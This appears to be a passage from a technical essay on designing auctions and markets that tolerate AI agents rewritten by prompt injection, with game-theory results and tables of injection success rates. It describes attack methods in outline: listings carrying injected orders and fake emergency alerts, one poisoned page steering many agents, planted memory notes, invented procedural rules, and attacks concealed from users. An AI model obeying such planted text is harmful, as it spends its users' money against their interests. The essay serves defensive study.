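Here *d* stands for any other action the participant could take, *H* for the recommended actions of the other non-faulty participants, and *F* for any actions by the faulty ones. The inequality must hold for every group of up to *k* faulty participants. When *k* is zero, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When *k* is *n* − 1, each participant's recommended action must be best whatever everyone else does, so it is a dominant strategy.

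Honest bidding in a second-price auction therefore passes this test for every *k*. But one faulty bidder who bids too much still gets an item that should have gone to someone else. Eliaz uses this example to explain why he also requires that the outcome still be one the designer's goal allows when up to *k* participants depart from the equilibrium.

The following example uses a mechanism from his paper. Five firms belong to a cooperative that has one machine to give away. The firms all know that firm A values it most, but the cooperative doesn't. Each firm would like the machine for itself. Failing that, it wants the machine to go to the firm that values it most, and it would rather the cooperative kept the machine than gave it to any other firm. Each firm's agent names a firm, and the rules tolerate one faulty agent:

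- If at least four agents name the same firm, it gets the machine.
- If exactly three agents name the same firm, it still gets the machine, unless the other two both name one other firm that neither of them represents. In that case, the firm named by the two gets it.
- If there is more disagreement, the cooperative usually keeps the machine.

Suppose a third party rewrites B's agent to name firm D. The other four agents name A, so A gets the machine. C's agent could change the result by also naming D, but it has no reason to, because C prefers A to D. The mechanism works even if the third party rewrites A's own agent instead, because the other four still name A.

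Eliaz's model suits rewritten agents because he assumes that faulty participants have preferences but fail to act on them. The designer's goal still depends on those preferences. Similarly, if firm A's agent is rewritten, an auditor should still judge the result by firm A's preferences.

### How many agents a designer needs

Eliaz proves that a designer can achieve a goal in this way if there are at least three agents, *k* is below *n*/2 − 1 and the goal meets two further conditions. The limit on *k* keeps the faulty agents short of a majority even if one other agent joins them. A designer needs at least five agents to tolerate one faulty agent, seven to tolerate two and nine to tolerate three.

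One of the further conditions requires the goal to allow any outcome that all participants, or all but one, rank at the top. The other, *k*-monotonicity, applies when a change in preferences makes the goal drop an outcome it used to allow. There must be some alternative that at least *k* + 1 participants considered no better than the dropped outcome before the change, and at least one of them must now prefer the alternative. This allows a group of *k* + 1 agents, which must include at least one that isn't faulty, to challenge a false consensus. A goal that follows one firm's wishes alone violates *k*-monotonicity, because nobody else could correct the result if that firm's agent were faulty.

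The main obstacle to using these results is that Eliaz assumes participants know one another's preferences. The four other agents could correct a false report from A's agent because they knew how much A valued the machine, but in an ordinary auction only A knows this.

No rule can solve this problem. To tolerate even one rewrite, the mechanism would have to choose the same winner when A's value is 10 as when it is 5, because a rewritten agent whose value is 10 can behave exactly like an honest agent whose value is 5. The same argument applies to B and then to C. We can get from any set of values to any other by changing one value at a time, so the mechanism would have to choose the same winner every time. Fault tolerance in Eliaz's sense is therefore realistic only where several agents have the same information, as when inspectors' agents all examine one machine.

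Overestimating *k* can be risky, although the airline in the earlier example could safely overestimate the rate of rewrites. Eliaz warns that a mechanism built for *k* faults may fail if at most *k* − 1 faults can occur. An equilibrium then has to withstand fewer deviations, so the mechanism may have additional equilibria, some of which may lead to bad outcomes.

### Settling for acceptable outcomes

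A designer may be willing to accept a less than ideal outcome after a rewrite. *Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025) lets the designer specify the outcomes it wants in each situation and a wider set it would accept. A mechanism is safe if its Nash equilibria produce exactly the wanted outcomes and the result remains acceptable when up to *k* agents deviate from an equilibrium.

This requires fewer agents. For a single item and participants with the same preferences as in the cooperative, Gavan and Penta show that safe mechanisms exist whenever *k* is below *n*/2, so three agents are enough to tolerate one deviation and seven are enough to tolerate three. In return, the designer must accept that nobody might get the item, and must accept at least one recipient besides the ideal one. A mechanism that is safe for *k* deviations is also safe for fewer, so overestimating *k* can't make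 it unsafe.

However, Gavan and Penta's model gives participants weaker incentives than Eliaz's. It uses ordinary Nash equilibrium, so an honest agent that expects some of the others to be rewritten may have a reason to change its own report. Under Eliaz's definition, an honest agent has no such reason as long as at most *k* agents are faulty.

The designer's punishments can make a mechanism unsafe. Gavan and Penta describe a regulator that oversees three firms, each with a monopoly in its own country. The third firm is deeply in debt. The regulator can keep the monopolies, open the markets to competition, or let the third firm go bankrupt and divide its market and debts between the other two. It wants to keep the monopolies if demand in the third country is low and to open the markets if demand is medium or high. The firms know the level of demand, but the regulator doesn't.

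When demand is high, all three firms prefer monopoly to competition, so they would all like to claim that demand is low. The regulator could break up this agreement by bankrupting the third firm when one firm contradicts the others. The 2023 version of *Safe Implementation* gives the firms' full rankings, and the first two firms like that outcome best when demand is high, so one of them would report the high demand.

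But suppose demand is low and the firms' agents honestly say so. An outsider who rewrites one agent to contradict the others can bankrupt the third firm. If the regulator considers this unacceptable, it can't use the threat, and Gavan and Penta show that it must then keep the monopolies when demand is high as well. An auditor should therefore check what each punishment would do if a rewritten agent triggered it, even if honest agents never would.

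Safety is easier to achieve when the designer can divide the goods. Gavan and Penta consider two divisible goods, with participants who differ in how much of one they would give up for the other. Small adjustments are enough to make honesty worthwhile, so the designer can keep the outcome arbitrarily close to the ideal after any number of deviations below *n*/2.

Other goals are impossible. A designer might want to ensure that nobody gets their least preferred outcome because of someone else's rewritten agent. But if there are at least as many participants as outcomes, and participants could have any preferences, then every outcome could be somebody's worst at once, so no mechanism can give the guarantee. Gavan and Penta also show that if the designer accepts only a single ideal outcome, the goal can be safe only if that outcome is the same in every situation.

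Like Eliaz, they assume that participants know one another's preferences, and they leave private information to future research. *Safe implementation in mixed Nash equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2025) extends the approach to equilibria in which participants randomize their choices.

### Harm to honest agents

A mechanism can give honest agents the right incentives and still leave them worse off after another agent is rewritten. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a property that Halpern introduced with Abraham, Dolev and Gonen in 2006 to cover this kind of harm. A set of strategies is *t*-immune if nobody who follows it becomes worse off when up to *t* others depart from it. Halpern contrasts this with resilience, an older idea about groups that cheat on purpose. A set of strategies is *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* participants can gain by deviating together.

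Halpern gives the example of a group of people bargaining at a table. If everyone stays, each gets a payoff of 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group can gain by leaving, so staying is resilient to every coalition. But it isn't even 1-immune, because one person who leaves for no good reason reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0. A third party who wanted to ruin a negotiation between AI agents would need to rewrite only one agent's preferences.

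Strategies that are both *k*-resilient and *t*-immune are (*k*, *t*)-robust. A Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, but Halpern notes that a robust equilibrium may not exist for other values of *k* and *t*. A trusted mediator can help, and participants in a large enough group can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. When they don't know one another's payoffs, this works in general if the number of participants, *n*, is greater than 3*k* + 3*t*. A market without a trusted auctioneer would thus need at least seven agents to handle one selfish deviator and one agent whose preferences have been rewritten.

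The second-price auction with values of 10, 8 and 6 shows how different these guarantees are.

| Guarantee | Does honest bidding meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant equilibrium | Yes, for any number of rewritten agents | Bidding one's value is best whatever others bid |
| Intended winner after one rewrite | No | If C's agent bids 50, C wins |
| Resilience to coalitions of two | No | If B bids 0 to help A, A pays 6 instead of 8 |
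| Immunity to one rewritten agent | No | If B's agent bids 12, A loses its gain of 2 |
| Safety against one rewrite | Only if any of the three firms is an acceptable winner | Any agent can win by bidding enough |

An honest bidder like A can lose the whole gain it would have made, but it never pays more than the machine is worth to it. If B's agent bids 9.90, A pays 9.90 and its gain falls from 2 to 0.10. If B's agent bids more than 10, A gets nothing and pays nothing. A designer can truthfully tell honest participants that they have no reason to change their bids and can't lose money, but can't promise that other people's security problems won't affect them.

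### Limits on one agent's influence

If each agent has little influence on the others, a few rewritten agents can't do much harm. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, measure this influence with a game's Lipschitz constant *L*, the most that one participant's change of action can alter another participant's payoff.

Their example is a pandemic in which each of *n* people chooses either to stay at home, for a fixed payoff, or to go out, for a payoff of 1 minus the fraction of the others who are out. One person's choice changes that fraction by 1/(*n* − 1), so with 101 people *L* is 0.01.

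When *k* agents are rewritten, an honest agent's payoff from its equilibrium action can fall by at most *kL*, and its payoff from some other action can rise by at most *kL*. The equilibrium action was at least as good before the rewrites, so the honest agent can gain at most 2*kL* by switching. With 101 people and five rewrites, this bound is 0.10. In this game the gain is actually at most 0.05, because other people's choices don't affect the payoff from staying at home.

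*Fault tolerance in large games* (2014) finds that two broad classes of large games can withstand some irrational behaviour and collusion without special design. But Gradwohl and Kalai point out that many players alone don't make a game large in this sense. If one person's choice can move someone's payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, then *L* is at least 1/4 however many people take part. A second-price auction with 101 bidders has the same problem, because one rewritten agent can eliminate the winner's entire gain.

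An auditor should measure influence near honest play as well as in the worst case. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) gives examples of games whose equilibria tolerate many faults even though faulty agents can greatly affect the others' best choices far from equilibrium. A worst-case test might therefore reject a mechanism that works well when most agents are honest.

A designer can also limit how much each report can affect the outcome. A differentially private mechanism chooses its outcome partly at random, so that changing one report multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes by at most *e*^ε, where ε is a number the designer chooses. Changing *k* reports multiplies it by at most *e*^(*k*ε). If ε is 0.1, five rewritten agents can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by at most 1.65. An honest participant whose payoffs are never negative would keep at least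 60% of the payoff it expected before the rewrites.

The randomness makes this approach unsuitable for small auctions. Suppose the three firms bid for the machine under a rule with an ε of 0.1 that treats them alike. Swapping A's and B's bids changes two reports and swaps the two firms' chances of winning. If A bids highest, its chance can therefore be at most *e*^0.2, or about 1.22, times B's, and likewise for C's. Since the three chances can't add up to more than 1, the firm that values the machine most wins at most 38% of the time, only slightly more than the 33% it would get if the seller drew lots. With thousands of participants, the reports together can strongly affect the result even though each has little influence.

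### When honesty is best only on average

Rewriting other agents' preferences can give an honest agent a reason to lie in a Bayesian mechanism, but not in a dominant-strategy one. The designer of a Bayesian mechanism can still limit how much an honest agent might gain by lying.

Let *δ* be the total variation distance between the distributions of the others' reports with and without rewrites. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If a third party rewrites one rival with probability 0.1, then *δ* is at most 0.1. Let *M* be the difference between the agent's highest and lowest possible payoffs.

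Changing the distribution by *δ* can change the agent's expected payoff from any given report by at most *δM*. The payoff from honesty may therefore fall by *δM* while the payoff from a lie rises by *δM*. Honesty was at least as good as the lie before, so

gain from lying ≤ 2*δM*

If honesty originally had an incentive margin above 2*δM*, it is still the best choice.

This bound can be far above the true figure. Take the direct version of Nisan's two-bidder auction, where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, software bids half of each reported value and the winner pays that bid. Suppose a third party rewrites the rival with probability 0.1 so that it bids zero. A bidder with value *v* whose software bids *x* then expects

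(*v* − *x*)(0.1 + 1.8*x*)

The bidder's honest bid is *v*/2, but the best bid is now *v*/2 − 1/36, which it can get by understating its value by about 0.056. Bidders with values below that amount would bid just above zero. The gain is 1.8 × (1/36)², or about 0.0014. Since *δ* is 0.1 and *M* is 1, the bound is 0.2, or 144 times the gain.

The bound is so loose because it allows for a rewrite that harms honest bidders and rewards liars. Here, the rewrite helps both. A rival that bids zero lets the honest bidder win more often, and lying saves only a little on the price.

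A different rewrite with the same probability creates a much stronger reason to lie. Suppose the honest bidder's value is 0.9, so its software bids 0.45, and the third party makes the rival bid slightly more than that with probability 0.1. If the bidder knew this, it could overstate its value just enough to beat the rewritten rival, raising its expected payoff from 0.365 to almost 0.41. The gain of about 0.045 is more than 30 times the earlier one, although *δ* hasn't changed. An auditor who tests only one kind of rewrite could badly underestimate the problem.

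The bound is more informative in Myerson's sale, where a seller who values the object at $0 originally expected the same payoff from honesty as from claiming $80. Suppose a third party makes a fifth of the $20 buyers' agents report $100. The probability of a $100 report rises from 50% to 60%, so *δ* is 0.1. The seller now expects $36.67 from honesty and $40 from lying, a gain of $3.33. If we average over whether trade happens, the seller's payoff ranges from $0 to $66.67, so the bound is $13.33.

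The designer can make honesty optimal again by creating an incentive margin. If the designer lowers the probability of trade when exactly one side is eager from 5/6 to 3/4 and keeps the same prices, the $0 seller expects $36 whether it is honest or lies. But when no rewrites occur, the probability that the buyer and seller miss a mutually beneficial trade rises from 1/12 to 1/8.

### Shared models and shared pages

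A ceiling of *k* rewritten agents is most believable when the third party has to attack each agent separately. Suppose nine agents use a mechanism that tolerates three faults, and each agent has a 5% chance of being rewritten (an illustrative figure). If the rewrites are independent, more than three agents are rewritten about once in 1,560 runs. If the agents share a model and read the same poisoned page, so that the attack works on all nine or none, the mechanism fails once in 20 runs, almost 80 times as often.

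Adding agents doesn't help in the second case, where one page affects every agent. With 21 agents, the mechanism could tolerate nine faults, and independent rewrites would almost never exceed that number, but a shared page would still make it fail once in 20 runs. Limits on individual influence fail for the same reason. In the game with 101 people, if all of an honest player's 100 opponents are rewritten, the bound 2*kL* equals 2, which is more than any player could gain or lose.

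A shared page also makes rewritten agents give the same answer. In the cooperative, suppose outsiders rewrite the agents of B and C, one more agent than the mechanism tolerates. If separate attackers make B's agent name D and C's agent name E, the three honest agents still name A, and A gets the machine. If both agents read a page with instructions to name D, then D gets it, so firm D has a motive to write such a page.

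Correlation affects the bound for Bayesian mechanisms differently. An honest agent facing eight others, each rewritten independently with probability 5%, must allow for a *δ* of up to 34%, the chance that at least one is rewritten. If the rewrites always happen together, *δ* is at most 5%. The honest agent then has less reason to lie, even though the designer is much more likely to get a disastrous outcome. An auditor therefore can't use the incentive bound to judge how safe the outcome is.

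For the same reason, an auditor should count the agents that could fail together before accepting a value of *k*. If nine agents are split evenly among three models, a mechanism that tolerates three faults can survive an attack that works on only one model. If four agents share a model, the mechanism can't survive an attack that works on that model. Using different models doesn't protect the mechanism if one page can mislead all of them, so the designer also needs some agents to get their information from somewhere else.

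## Estimating how often agents are rewritten

To use these bounds, a designer has to know how likely a third party is to rewrite an agent, how far the rewrite moves the agent's preferences, and how many agents it reaches at once. The likelihood has two parts:

*q* = *e* × *s*

Here *e* is the probability that hostile text reaches the agent before a binding move, and *s* is the probability that the text works once the agent has read it. If one listing in 20 contains hostile text that works 2% of the time, *q* is 0.1%. But a seller who attacks its own auction puts the text in the one listing that every bidder reads, so *e* is 1 and *q* is 2%. Experimenters expose the agents to hostile text on purpose, so their results can help estimate *s* but not *e*.

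### Payments diverted in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft released in October 2025. Each customer has an assistant agent, and each business (a restaurant or a building contractor) has a service agent. A customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistant searches for businesses, reads their descriptions, exchanges messages with some of them, receives offers and pays for an order.

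The customer values an order that meets every requirement at twice the average price of the items, and any other order at nothing. If the average price is $20, a customer who pays $20 for the right order gains $20, and one who pays $20 at a restaurant without the required seating loses $20.

In the manipulation experiments, a business put misleading text in its own description. The researchers tried fake credentials, invented reviews, warnings about rivals, an injected instruction to choose the business, and a stronger injection that posed as an emergency alert. They measured the average number of payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible three. A chart shows the averages for each model, but the text gives only a few exact figures.

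| Model | Payments to the manipulating business |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect from any manipulation |
| GPT-4.1 | Typically under 1.0 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Typically under 1.0 of 3, but 1.6 for restaurants with the stronger injection |
| GPT-4o | Often all payments under injection; more than usual under ordinary persuasion |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B | Often all payments under injection; fake credentials and invented reviews also worked |
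| Qwen3-14B | Too few completed purchases to judge |

A share of payments is not yet a rewrite rate, because the business would have made some sales with an honest description. Let *m* be the share it received and *h* the share it would have received anyway. If a rewritten agent always pays the manipulator, then

*s* = (*m* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *m* is 1.6/3, or 53%. *s* is 30% if an honest description would have brought in a third of the payments (an illustrative figure), and 53% if it would have brought in none. The 1.6 needs some caution because Bansal and colleagues call it a drop, which is an odd word for a higher payment to a manipulator.

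The share *h* also depends on speed. In a separate experiment, the assistants chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. A manipulator that answers quickly will therefore collect money even from agents that ignore its text.

A diverted payment doesn't show what changed inside the agent. An assistant that believes a fake award is still trying to find its customer a good meal. The stronger injection combined an order with false claims that rivals were closed or under investigation, so a payment to the attacker could come from a changed belief, a changed preference or obedience. The agents also read the text before they paid, so the results apply to a rewrite before a binding move. They don't show whether an agent would keep to a deal it had already made.

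The models are old by now. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Sonnet 4.5, the newest in the table, in September 2025.

### Newer models and fraudulent sellers

Newer models still buy from dishonest sellers. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One deceptive agent controlled several of the sellers under different names. It described poor cars as better ones and replaced any name whose ratings fell too low with a new one. The buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

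Fraudulent sellers took less than 5% of revenue when they were three of the twelve sellers, and 10–17% when they were nine. With nine, the Sonnet and GPT buyers lost more than the Gemini buyers. The buyers also grew more cautious, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. The revenue share doesn't count any good purchases they gave up. Instructions to check each listing's price and the seller's ratings cut the fraudulent share by roughly 30% in a market with six fraudulent sellers. Karten and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

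This experiment is better evidence of how large a false belief can be than of how often one occurs. A poor car is worth $5,000 to a buyer, and a car in mint condition costs at least $42,500. A buyer who pays the mint price for a poor car therefore loses at least $37,500, more than seven times the car's value. Nothing in this market supports assuming that *b*, the limit on how far a rewrite moves an agent's valuation, is a small fraction of the price.

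Nobody injected new goals into the buyers, so the results apply only to beliefs. They also don't show that Sonnet 4.6 is weaker than Sonnet 4.5, because the market and the deception differ from Microsoft's.

### Opponents trained on profit

In both of these markets, the experimenters decided in advance what kinds of deception to use. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) let the attacker learn, with profit as the only feedback. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The attacker, GPT-5.2, played the opponent in four economic games. Over five rounds, a search program produced about 60 variants of GPT-5.2's instructions, keeping those that earned the most in each round. Each of six target models then played 20 games against the original opponent and 20 against the improved one.

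In the bargaining game, two players split 100 and each has a cost of 30. A deal therefore leaves 40 to share, and either player can get zero by refusing. If the opponent gains more than 40, the target has accepted a deal that is worse than no deal.

| Target | Opponent's gain before search | Opponent's gain after search | Target's result after search | Target's result with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
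| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

An auditor who tested only the original opponent would have seen roughly equal splits and passed all six models.

The averages for GPT-5.2 also let us estimate separately how often it made a deal and how much it lost when it did. Every completed deal adds 40 to the two players' combined result, but their average results add up to only 26. If both averages come from the same 20 games, 13 of those games ended in a deal, and GPT-5.2 lost an average of about 20 in each. An auditor who looked only at its average loss of 13 across all games would miss that the agent usually either refused or lost heavily.

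The pattern was similar in the other games. In an auction where each bidder valued the item at 30 and the winner paid its own bid, the opponent's average gain against Kimi-K2 rose from 4.45 to 27.35. The opponent could only have earned that much by persuading Kimi-K2 to bid almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues found that the trained opponents relied less on injected commands than on bargaining pressure and false claims about procedure. Some misstated how the game calculated payoffs, and others invented limits on the bids the system would accept. A dominant-strategy mechanism doesn't prevent this kind of false belief. If a bidder in a second-price auction believes the system will reject any bid above 3, it will bid at most 3, even if it values the item more. The designer can reduce this risk by having the auction software itself state the rules and reject invalid bids, through a channel that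 other participants can't write to.

To protect the targets, the researchers had each model summarise its worst games as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. Every target then made a profit on average against the same opponent, though far less than the 20 it would get from an equal split. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the rules also protected most targets against a newly trained opponent, while a minority needed further rounds.

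These results put a lower limit on what an adaptive adversary could achieve, since a longer search might find something better. They don't measure changes in preferences, because a target that accepts a bad deal after reading a false payoff formula may still be trying to maximise its payoff. All six targets are also older than the models released in late 2026.

### Hostile participants in a mediated market

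In a simulated market from July 2026, experimenters measured how much hostile agents could harm honest ones. The 18 agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. Each specialised in making certain goods and had to trade for others within a limited network of contacts. The experimenters compared eight conditions over 200 rounds while gradually adding hostile agents, and mediation worked best. They then revised the hostile agents' instructions several times to better attack the mediated market. The most effective attack cut the honest agents' utility by 13.3%, but the market didn't collapse.

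The 13.3% is relevant to immunity, the guarantee that honest agents are no worse off when others depart from the rules. The market lacks full immunity, but the attacks in this experiment did limited harm. The result doesn't help estimate *q*, because the experimenters chose which agents were hostile.

The attackers were also hostile participants, not rewritten agents. An agent that a third party rewrites in round 100 may have a good record and partners who trust it, so it could do more damage than a newcomer, but its user may notice and restore it. The 13.3% does not include the loss to the rewritten agent's own user, which in an auction is often the largest loss.

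### Injection success rates in late 2026

Developers and security companies measure *s* more directly by hiding instructions in material that an agent reads while working. Most of these tests don't involve a market, but they cover much newer models.

Anthropic published such figures in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on tests of the new model. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time.

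The security company Gray Swan began publishing independent results for many models in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's best and worst figures for injection within 15 attempts, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
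|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to a version 2.0 of its injection benchmark, so the July figures may not be strictly comparable with the later ones. But the gap between 2% and 94% is far too large for a change of version to explain. A designer who lets users bring any agent therefore can't rely on a single value of *s*.

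OpenAI's newer models appear to do better than GPT-5.6 Sol, though on a different test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from October, in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injection attempts but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive through outside content. The indirect figure, which implies a failure rate of about 2.9%, is the relevant one for a bidder's agent reading a seller's listing.

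An agent that resists every attack in a test may still carry a meaningful risk. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios for Opus 5 working in a web browser. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will face, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). In practice, attackers choose the scenarios, so the rate could be higher.

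The average also depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. The contest may have included other attacks besides injection. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at least once, so skilled attackers succeed more often than the average suggests.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt had the same independent chance *s* of success, an attacker with *n* attempts would succeed with probability

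1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

We can check this against published figures for Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 from a test where the agent operated a graphical interface.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
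| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

A persistent attacker succeeds far more often than the single-attempt rate suggests but less often than the formula predicts, most likely because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time in the graphical one. An auditor should therefore test the agent in the software it will use for the auction. Added safeguards lowered the 78.6% success rate to 57.1%.

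The designer has some control over *n*, the number of attempts to rewrite an agent. A sealed auction with one fixed listing gives the seller roughly one attempt at each agent, while a negotiation with 15 messages gives the other side up to 15. Attempts within a negotiation aren't independent, because the agent can still see the earlier failed ones, which might make it more suspicious or less resistant.

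### How many agents at once

Uneven vulnerability also affects how many agents fail together. Suppose attacks on a model work half the time in one situation out of five and never work in the others. The model's average failure rate is 10%. But two agents running on this model face the same situation in the same auction, so both fail in 5% of auctions (1/5 × 1/2 × 1/2), instead of the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

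Using different models helps less than a designer might hope. NIST, the US standards agency, joined Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers in publishing the results of a large public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from more than one developer.

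The participants also had to hide the attack from the user by making the agent's final reply look normal. A designer who relies on users to notice a rewrite and restore their agents should therefore expect this to happen less often.

The competition shows that attacks can transfer between models, but it doesn't give the probability that one page will rewrite, say, four of nine bidders. To estimate that probability, an experimenter has to expose all nine to the same page and count how many it rewrites in each run.

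### Planted memories

Unlike text on a page, a false note in an agent's memory can affect many later transactions after one successful attack. Suppose an agent takes part in 50 auctions. If each has a hostile listing with a 2% chance of working, the attacker makes 50 attempts and should expect to rewrite the agent's preferences in one auction. If the attacker instead makes a single attempt, with a 2% chance of planting a note that the agent follows in all 50 auctions, the expected number of affected auctions is also one. The harm is more concentrated in the second case, because the agent has a 98% chance of being safe in every auction and a 2% chance of being compromised in all of them.

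The market experiments don't estimate the chance that an agent is rewritten. Bansal and colleagues kept their market static, so nothing an assistant learned from one purchase affected the next. Buyers in *Agent Bazaar* saw a record of their last ten purchases, but the record was accurate. An experimenter could falsify one entry, such as the quality of a car from a particular seller, and measure how the buyer's later bids change. The experimenter would also have to give sellers stable names, because *Agent Bazaar* hides their identities from buyers.

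### A test with the rewrite before or after the report

In all of these experiments, the target still had a binding choice to make when it encountered the hostile text. To measure how much protection an early binding report gives, a designer would need to compare the same agent in the same mechanism with the text placed before the report and after it.

The lease in the earlier example would work well for this. A light user whose agent reports honestly and runs the machine gently gains 3. The hostile text makes the agent value the machine as a heavy user would.

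| Version | Before the report | After the report | User's gain if the text fails | User's gain if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Neutral text | Neutral text | 3 | – |
| Early | Hostile text | Neutral text | 3 | 0 |
| Late | Neutral text | Hostile text | 3 | 0 |
| Late, with a speed limiter | Neutral text | Hostile text | 3 | 3 |

In the early version, a rewritten agent either takes the heavy lease for 5 or takes the light one for 3 and pays the surcharge of 2. Either way, its user pays 5 for hard running worth 5 to them and ends up with 0. In the late version, the agent already has the light lease, so it runs the machine hard and its user again gets 0. A successful rewrite costs the user 3 in both versions, so any difference in average loss reflects how often the text works. If users lose 0.3 on average in the early version and 0.6 in the late one, *s* is 10% before the report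 and 20% after it. Agents also make ordinary mistakes, so the experimenter should subtract the average loss in the control version before calculating *s*.

Each run should use a fresh copy of the agent with the same model, brief and tools, and the version it gets should be chosen at random. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 200 runs per version. For rates of 2% and 4%, it needs about 1,140 per version.

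Those figures assume independent runs, so thousands of copies of one attack don't count as thousands of tests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more injection attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one. The experimenter should use many distinct attacks and try each one both before and after the report. An adaptive version should also run a search like the one by Wang and colleagues, with the same number of tries at each position. A text that works well before the report may work poorly after it, so reusing the best early attack could make the late position look too safe.

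Two further changes to the experiment would show what the hostile text altered. The experimenter could give some agents a verified statement of the facts after the text. An agent that had only acquired a false belief should then run the machine gently again. For the others, the experimenter could raise the surcharge from 2 to 5, which is more than the 4 needed to deter an agent with a heavy user's preferences. An agent that still runs the machine hard is probably following an order, so the designer should rely on the speed limiter instead of payments.

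The same set-up can supply the missing figure for groups. The experimenter would let several agents lease machines at once, show them all the same page and record how many fail in each run. The share of runs with more than *k* failures estimates the probability that a mechanism built to tolerate *k* rewritten agents will face too many. To test planted memories, the experimenter would put the hostile text in the agent's saved notes during one session and offer the lease in the next.

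## Choosing when a report becomes final

Suppose an agent bids 10 on Monday and 5 on Wednesday. The designer can hold the agent to its first report, use the last report that arrives before a deadline, or accept the change only after the user confirms it through a channel the agent doesn't control. This choice determines which rewrites can still affect the outcome and whether users can correct mistakes and respond to news.

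### First-report and last-report rules

In the sealed second-price auction for the used machine, firms A, B and C have values of 10, 8 and 6 (in thousands of dollars). Suppose bidding is open from Monday to Friday, and A's agent bids 10 on Monday, reads a forged inspection report on Wednesday and then bids 5. Under a first-report rule, the bid of 10 counts, so A wins and pays 8. Under a last-report rule, the bid of 5 counts, so B wins and pays 6, and A misses a gain of 2.

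If the agent reads the forgery on Monday, before it has bid, the result is reversed. The agent bids 5. On Wednesday A's user notices and restores the agent, which then bids 10. The last-report rule uses the corrected bid, while the first-report rule holds A to the third party's figure of 5.

| What happens | First-report rule | Last-report rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite before the first bid, repaired by Friday | A misses a gain of 2 | A wins and gains 2 |
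| Rewrite before the first bid, never noticed | A misses a gain of 2 | A misses a gain of 2 |
| Rewrite after the first bid, never noticed | A wins and gains 2 | A misses a gain of 2 |
| A learns on Wednesday that the machine really is cracked and worth 5 | A wins, pays 8 and loses 3 | A loses the auction, as it should |

No rule that uses only the agent's reports can solve this problem, because a late forgery and a real crack produce the same reports. Using the median of five daily bids would filter out a rewrite that lasted two days, but it would also ignore a crack that A discovered on Thursday.

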